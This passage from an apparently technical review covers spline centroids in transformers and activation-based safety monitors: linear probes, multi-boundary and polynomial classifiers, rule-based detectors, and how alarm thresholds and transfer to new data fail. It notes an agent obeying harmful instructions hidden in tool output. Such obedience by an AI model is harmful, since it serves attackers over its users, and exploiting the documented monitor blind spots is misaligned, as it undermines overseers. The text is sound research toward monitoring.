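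The sum poses another problem in GPT-2. A feed-forward block in GPT2-Large adds its 1,280 outputs to the residual stream, and the sum of those outputs is 1,280 times their mean. But the layer normalisation before every later block, and before the final step that scores words, subtracts the mean. If the centroid covers the whole block, it therefore measures how the input affects a quantity that the rest of the model doesn't use. It still reflects which neurons are on, so it can carry useful information, but the weight it gives each neuron needn't match that neuron's influence on the next word. Llama models don't have this problem because their normalisation doesn't subtract the mean.

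Walker and colleagues compared probes built from activations with probes built from centroids of the feed-forward block in Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe used the difference at layer 12 between the mean for likely tokens and the mean for unlikely tokens, in text that made no factual claims. The centroid probes generalised better to true and false statements. They interpret this as a sign that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement and not the concept of truth. A simpler possibility is that true statements tend to be more plausible than false ones, and the centroid probe is better at detecting plausibility. Anyone who wants to use the probe as a truth detector would need to test it on false statements that sound plausible.

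When BLOOM language models of increasing size were compared with the vision model DINOv2, the larger models' centroids were more similar to DINOv2's. Earlier researchers had applied this method to activations, so the result suggests that centroids preserve a known pattern, but not that they are a better description.

### What the summed slopes leave out

A spline centroid records slopes, so it can miss a feature that a network uses only linearly. For example, the centroid of y = x₁ + ReLU(x₂) is (1, 0) when x₂ is negative and (1, 1) when x₂ is positive. It doesn't depend on x₁, even though x₁ determines almost all of the output if x₁ ranges from −100 to 100 and x₂ from −1 to 1. This could matter a good deal in transformers, because the residual stream carries information past each block by addition. The hypothesis therefore seems better suited to the features that control a block's nonlinear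 step than to everything a model represents.

Adding up the rows loses information too. A map that copies two numbers has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a map that swaps them has the same rows in reverse order, so both have the centroid (1, 1). Rows with opposite signs can cancel completely. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the rows apart. It trains one SAE on the input of a feed-forward block and another on its output, and penalises the Jacobian between the two sets of features so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. The resulting features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs. This method describes which features affect which others, but it lacks the convenience of a single vector for each input.

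Walker and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the radii, which define the power diagram together with the centroids. As the example with region 10 showed, changing a neuron's constant moves a region without moving its spline centroid, so a list of centroids doesn't contain the thresholds at which features begin to matter.

In a transformer, the slopes are accurate only near the input. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, also treat a network as an affine map that depends on the input, but warn that plain gradients often yield brittle features. A spline centroid is the plain gradient of the summed outputs. In Walker and colleagues' image tests, averaging neighbouring centroids gave a much clearer picture than a single one, and an image classifier trained to resist adversarial examples gave a clearer one still. The clarity therefore depends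 partly on how smooth the network is.

Each centroid needs only one backward pass, and Walker and colleagues estimate that centroids take 10 to 15 percent longer to extract than activations. Their timings for the DINO and handwritten-digit experiments fit this estimate, but the Llama probes took about five times as long with centroids (2,329 seconds) as with activations (470 seconds). They consider even this difference minor compared with the other computation needed to run the model.

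There don't appear to be any independent replications or detailed replies yet. The evidence on language models also lacks the kind of intervention that has been most convincing for directions. Researchers can overwrite an activation and see whether the answer changes from "Soccer" to "Rugby", but they can't overwrite a spline centroid this way because the model doesn't pass centroids from layer to layer. To change a centroid, they have to either move the activation until different neurons switch on or edit the weights, and both can affect the output in other ways.

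## Monitoring with one flat boundary or several

An activation monitor reads a model's activations as it runs, without changing them, and raises an alarm when they resemble those of harmful requests or behaviour. The operator can then stop the model, or send the conversation to a person or a more expensive monitor. Such monitors could become more important because, as Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues note in *GAVEL* (2026), the intermediate reasoning of future AI agents may be hard for people to interpret.

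In principle, a model's activations contain no information beyond the text it receives, because the model computes them from that text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that an ideal monitor with all of that text could do at least as well as one that reads activations. Activations are useful because a small classifier can read them as the model runs, with little computation. The simplest such classifier is a linear probe, which uses a single flat boundary to divide activation space into a safe side and a harmful side.

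### When one threshold fails

Suppose safe activations lie near 0 on some axis, one kind of harm lies near +3, and another lies near −3. A probe that flags everything above 1.5 catches the harm at +3 and misses the one at −3. Lowering the threshold to −4 catches both but also flags every safe activation. A probe with two thresholds, which flags everything above 1.5 or below −1.5, catches both without flagging the safe activations.

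With more dimensions, each threshold becomes a flat boundary, and the safe region becomes a shape with flat sides. The monitor flags an activation that falls on the unsafe side of any boundary, so it amounts to several linear probes joined by "or". Each added probe can add false alarms. If 30 probes each flagged 1 percent of safe inputs, independently of one another, together they would flag 26 percent. A safe region of this kind also can't have dents or gaps. If the harmful activations lay near 0 and the safe ones near +3 and −3, the monitor would have to join its two probes with "and", flagging an activation only when both probes did.

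Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which makes a single boundary more likely to work. If both harms also had a value of 2 on a second axis, where safe activations are near 0, one threshold at 1 on that axis would catch both. A network that stored two features in opposite directions would also produce the pattern at +3 and −3, so a monitor's need for two boundaries isn't evidence that meaning depends on the region.

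### Safety Polytope

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, built a monitor of this kind and named it Safety Polytope. Its polytope is not one of the linear regions that Black and colleagues studied. The sides of a linear region come from the network's own neurons, whereas Chen and colleagues learn the sides of the safe region from labelled examples:

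1. Record the activation at the last token of a text.
2. Pass it through a learned layer with a ReLU, which turns it into 16,384 numbers, most of them zero.
3. Compare these numbers with up to 60 flat boundaries, and flag the text if it crosses any of them.

Training pushes each safe example inside all the boundaries and each unsafe example beyond one of them. The texts are labelled only as safe or unsafe, but some boundaries specialised anyway. One responded most strongly to bullying, for example, and another to kidnapping. Many others were rarely crossed.

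Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on BeaverTails, a dataset of about 330,000 texts covering 14 kinds of harm. With all the data together, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | One boundary | Several boundaries | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 81.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 79.5% | 80.3% | 83.1% |

Using several flat boundaries instead of one added 0.8 to 2 points. A neural network with about as many parameters added another 1.7 to 2.8 points, so a flat-sided region wasn't the best shape either.

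The gaps were larger when Chen and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each kind of harm. Several boundaries typically beat one by about 3 points, and on misinformation by about 20. The example with two harms predicts the opposite. If extra boundaries help because different harms lie in different directions, they should help most when all 14 kinds are mixed together.

Failed training is a more likely explanation. In two of the single-boundary tests, every run scored exactly 50.0 percent, which is what a monitor gets on balanced data by always giving the same answer. One of those tests was on animal abuse in Ministral-8B, but in Qwen2-1.5B a single boundary scored 93.5 percent on animal abuse, better than any larger number of boundaries. Chen and colleagues also report the best of seven boundary counts for each kind of harm, which favours several boundaries even if the count makes no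 difference. For 8 of the 14 kinds, the reported accuracies for Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B are identical, including the margins of error, which looks like a copying mistake. The results for all the data together are more trustworthy.

Even those results don't show how well a plain linear probe would do, because the single boundary comes after a ReLU layer. In the example above, a layer that computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) would move the two harms to (3, 0) and (0, 3) and leave the safe activations near (0, 0). One flat boundary, where the two outputs add up to 1.5, then separates both harms from the safe group.

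### Two boundaries per category

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, July 2026) extends Safety Polytope by replacing the learned layer with a sparse autoencoder, grouping the unsafe examples in each category into clusters, and starting training with one boundary per cluster. In Qwen3.5-9B, the method assigned two boundaries to 12 of the 14 categories and was about 95 to 99 percent accurate on each category with a reported result. In the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, it assigned two boundaries to 10 categories.

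Uehara and colleagues consider this consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, since so few flat boundaries were enough. But their method could hardly have chosen fewer. It picks the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, so it needs at least two clusters. Their separate search based on accuracy also started at two boundaries. The results therefore don't show whether one boundary would have worked as well.

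They also tried curved boundaries, by enclosing each group of unsafe examples in a cone. A cone whose sides are 90 degrees from its axis is a flat boundary, so the monitor could learn how much to curve each boundary. In Qwen3.5-9B, cones changed accuracy by at most half a point in 11 of the 12 categories with results for both kinds of monitor, and raised it by 1.7 points in the other.

### Polynomial probes

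The most useful comparison for plain linear probes comes from Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with a linear probe and adds higher powers:

score = b + w · z + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ · z)² + (third to fifth powers)

Here z is the activation, averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, and each uᵣ is a learned direction with weight λᵣ. In the example with two harms, the score x² − 2.25 is positive at both +3 and −3 and negative near 0, so one squared term can replace two thresholds. Oldfield and colleagues train the linear probe first, freeze it, and then train the higher terms one power at a time. An operator can stop after any term, and stopping after the linear term gives an ordinary linear probe.

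They trained it to recognise harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training and 1,700 test prompts. They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that set off an alarm).

| Model | Linear probe | Fifth-order polynomial | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 88.49 |
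| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 85.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 87.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 83.77 |

The polynomial gained between 0.04 and 1.35 points over the linear probe. On Gemma it had 257 times as many parameters. The differences were larger for some kinds of harm. At a later layer of Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes.

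Choosing a better layer can improve a linear probe as much as adding the extra terms. For the table, Oldfield and colleagues chose between two layers of each model, 16 and 20 for Llama-3.2-3B. When they later tried more layers, a linear probe at layer 12 scored 84.62, slightly above the polynomial's score at layer 16. The polynomial scored 84.78 at layer 12, only 0.16 points higher than the linear probe.

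The linear part alone also seems to be enough to classify most prompts. In another test, Oldfield and colleagues used the higher terms only when the score so far was uncertain. This often worked about as well as using every term on every prompt, and on average it used only slightly more parameters than the linear probe.

Across the two studies, there are seven comparisons on a complete dataset. In all seven, one flat boundary came within 2 points of several boundaries or a polynomial. (In Chen and colleagues' three comparisons, the single boundary had the help of a ReLU layer.)

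Linear probes can also do as well as much larger monitors. At layer 40 of Gemma, a probe with 5,377 parameters had an F1 score of 86.9, compared with 86.6 for GPT-4o mini and 76.9 for Llama Guard 3, a safety model with 8 billion parameters. The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on this dataset's labels and the other two models date from 2024. Oldfield and colleagues also cite two monitoring systems from 2025, one of them from Anthropic, in which a probe checks every input and passes uncertain cases to a language model. The one production system they cite, at the Japanese company Rakuten, uses probes on SAE features to detect personal information.

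### Toxicity and linear regions

*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) presents a monitor built directly from linear regions. For each token, the monitor computes the share of gates in a layer's feed-forward block that are on and the distance from the activation to the nearest gate's boundary.

They then summarise both numbers over the whole text, taking the average, minimum and standard deviation of each, plus the maximum for the share of open gates. That makes seven numbers per layer, or 224 for the 32 layers of Llama2-7B. The summary discards most of the spline code, since it records how many gates are open but not which ones.

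A linear classifier using these 224 numbers separated toxic from harmless texts with an AUC of 99.2 percent. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 50 percent. Six existing toxicity classifiers scored between 65 and 82 percent on the same texts, but they hadn't been trained on this dataset.

The classifier may have learned to recognise where a text came from instead of whether it was toxic. The same features identified almost perfectly which of seven sources a text came from. Some of the harmless texts came from a collection of general-knowledge questions that supplied no toxic ones. Balestriero and colleagues made many of the toxic texts by inserting a sentence from one dataset into a document from another. An inserted sentence could change the minimum, maximum or spread of a feature even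 if the sentence was not toxic.

An appendix reports a lower score of 89.8 for Llama2-7B when the harmless texts include clean Wikipedia comments from the same collection as many of the toxic ones. This fits the suspicion about sources, although according to the main text, the dataset behind the higher score also included such comments. Balestriero and colleagues also didn't train a linear probe on the raw activations. The results therefore suggest that linear regions contain information about a text, but not that they are a better basis for a monitor than directions.

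### Rules made from several detectors

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld and colleagues combine detectors using "and" as well as "or". They train a network to detect 23 elements of a model's behaviour, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing tax. People then write rules that combine these elements. The rule for a tax scam requires both a threat and discussion of tax. The rule for phishing requires that the model is creating content and that the content asks someone to click on or provide something, or involves personal information. The elements can appear at different points in a conversation.

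Rozenfeld and colleagues compared this method on Mistral-7B with a classifier trained to recognise nine kinds of misuse directly from activations. The rules had an average AUC of 99 percent, compared with 97 percent for the classifier, and a false alarm rate below 1 percent, compared with 7 percent. The largest improvement was on phishing, where the classifier flagged 35 percent of harmless conversations and the rules flagged almost none.

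Most of these rules don't need more than one boundary, however. If each element is either present (1) or absent (0), the phishing rule is the same as

3 × creating content + click + provide + personal information > 3.5

The left side can't exceed 3 without "creating content", but it reaches at least 4 when "creating content" is present with any of the other elements. Eight of the nine rules can be written this way.

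The rule for romance scams is the exception. It requires emotional engagement, a request, and either building trust or pretending to be human. When emotional engagement is present, the rule should fire for "click" with "build trust" and for "send money" with "pretend to be human". It should not fire for "click" with "send money" or for "build trust" with "pretend to be human". Whatever the weights, the scores of the two cases that should fire add up to the same total as the scores of the two that shouldn't, so no single threshold can separate them.

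The rules' advantage therefore probably comes more from their elements, which people chose with these kinds of misuse in mind, than from the extra boundaries. The experiment also doesn't test linear probes, since the detector is a recurrent network that reads several layers at once. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, which may have made the elements easier to recognise than in real use.

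### From a score to an alarm

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a score, and a good AUC doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. Gao tested monitors at thresholds chosen in advance to give a fixed rate of false alarms. A monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUC of 95.7 percent but caught only 64 percent of them at the threshold for 5 percent false alarms. Another monitor, which predicted whether a model would refuse a request, had an AUC of 93.5 percent and caught 72 percent of refusals at its 5 percent threshold. Both monitors combined activations with information visible in the text.

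The gap was wider for an AI agent that uses tools. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow a harmful instruction hidden in a tool's output. Its AUC was 92 percent, but at the 5 percent threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed such an instruction at least once. Gao had required at least 40 such cases, so the test was slightly too small. Gao's main monitors were no better at controlling false alarms. Thresholds meant to allow a 10 percent false alarm rate produced rates between 18.7 and 20 percent.

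The test was difficult partly because each task consisted of ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the task. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of flagging each safe attempt, independently of the others, it will raise a false alarm on about 40 percent of tasks with ten safe attempts. A threshold chosen for single inputs can therefore be far too low for long tasks.

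Choosing a threshold also takes dozens of safe examples. Suppose a researcher collects n safe cases and sets the threshold at their highest score. The probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5 percent is 0.95ⁿ, which is below 5 percent only when n is at least 59. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 safe cases, so the procedure set no threshold.

These problems affect monitors with boundaries of any shape. But they limit what we can conclude from the earlier comparisons, because none measured how many harmful inputs monitors with one boundary and monitors with several would catch at the same low rate of false alarms.

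### Transfer to new inputs

If a model represents harm along the same direction everywhere, one probe should also work on inputs unlike its training data. Oldfield and colleagues tested this by applying monitors trained on WildGuardMix to three other datasets, using layer 40 of Gemma and the same threshold throughout.

| New dataset | Harmful caught, linear | Harmful caught, polynomial | Harmless flagged, linear | Harmless flagged, polynomial |
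|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 99.0% | 100.0% | – | – |
| ToxicChat | 78.7% | 82.2% | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 85.4% | 90.0% | 32.6% | 32.0% |

The linear probe still caught most of the harmful prompts, as the direction view predicts, but it raised many false alarms on the two datasets that include harmless prompts. (The third, HarmBench, contains only harmful ones.) Oldfield and colleagues think the main reason is that the datasets define harm differently. For example, one ToxicChat prompt asks for a love story in which the girl dies. It is labeled harmless, but the nonlinear monitors flagged it.

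The polynomial had a larger advantage here than on the original test set, with an F1 score of 57.7 on ToxicChat against 46.3 for the linear probe. Some of this advantage may be due to the fixed threshold. Suppose harmless training examples score around −2 and harmful ones around +2, so the threshold is 0. If the scores in a new dataset are around +1 and +5, the probe flags everything, although its direction still separates the two groups and a threshold of 3 would work. If harmless examples scored higher than harmful ones, as happened with colour in OthelloGPT, no new threshold would help. Resetting the threshold on each dataset would distinguish these cases, but Oldfield and colleagues don't report that test.

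A change of data usually affects performance more than the shape of the boundary does. On Gemma, the linear probe's F1 score fell from 97.8 on prompts held back from the training data to 88.0 on the official test set. The polynomial probe's score fell by nearly as much. Uehara and colleagues tested a monitor for Qwen2-1.5B on a separate set of 482 prompts. Compared with the model alone, the monitor raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4 to 84.1 percent, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed through from 96.5 to 89.3 percent.

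*GAVEL* reports mixed results on transfer. Its training examples were in English, but it caught 86 to 98 percent of four kinds of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin, with a false alarm rate of at most 2 percent. That suggests the model represents these elements similarly in all three languages. But on ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset, the false alarm rate rose to 8.8 percent.

A probe can fail to transfer even if features don't have local meanings. The definition of harm may have changed, or the probe may have learned something that only happened to accompany harm in its training data. A linear readout can also fail on unusual combinations of features even if each feature is a direction, as the earlier results on linear accessibility showed. Researchers could test the region view more directly by fitting a separate probe in each cluster of activations and checking whether these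 probes outperform a single probe on new data. None of the monitoring studies here did this.

If meanings are local, a monitor should also check whether an activation is close to the ones it was trained on. A linear probe has no such check, and its confidence grows with distance from the boundary. A probe trained on safe activations near 0 and harmful ones near 3 would be more confident about an activation at 10 than about one at 3, even though there were no training examples near 10. This confidence may be justified if a larger value means more of the same feature, as the direction view holds, but on the region view the activation could mean something else.

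A clustering model like Shafran and colleagues' could provide this check, because it estimates how common activations are in each part of the space. The need for this check is an inference from the region view, and none of these monitors includes one. The check would probably make sense on the direction view too, because thresholds and definitions of harm can fail to transfer even when directions transfer.

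### Choosing the layer and the threshold

The best layer for a monitor varies from model to model. Uehara and colleagues tested monitors with two boundaries at layers throughout several models. In Qwen2-1.5B, average accuracy rose from 81 percent in the early layers to 89 percent in the last one. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, it ranged from 91 percent at layers 4 and 24 to 98.5 percent at layer 30. (The paper's text describes the differences between layers as about 3 points, but its own table shows nearly 8 for both of these models.)

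Oldfield and colleagues found that earlier layers worked better in Llama models, with the best results at layer 12 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 10 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Uehara and colleagues used question-answer pairs and took the activation at the last token, while Oldfield and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens of a prompt.

Plateaus could make the choice of layer even more important, because the output may switch suddenly while an early-layer score changes gradually. Suppose an activation moves from a harmless request towards a harmful one, and an early-layer probe's score rises evenly from 0 to 1. The model's behaviour stays the same until the score reaches 0.6, and then it switches. A monitor with a threshold of 0.3 would flag activations scoring between 0.3 and 0.6, which still produce harmless behaviour, and one with a threshold of 0.9 would miss those between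 0.6 and 0.9, which produce harmful behaviour. In a late layer, where the activations have already separated towards the two ends, almost any threshold between them would work.

Developers would then have to set the threshold for an early-layer monitor by what the model does, and not only by whether people consider the prompt harmful. This too is an inference, because studies have measured plateaus and the accuracy of monitors at different layers, but none tracked a monitor's score and the model's behaviour along the same path. It may also matter little in practice if real activations rarely lie close to a border.
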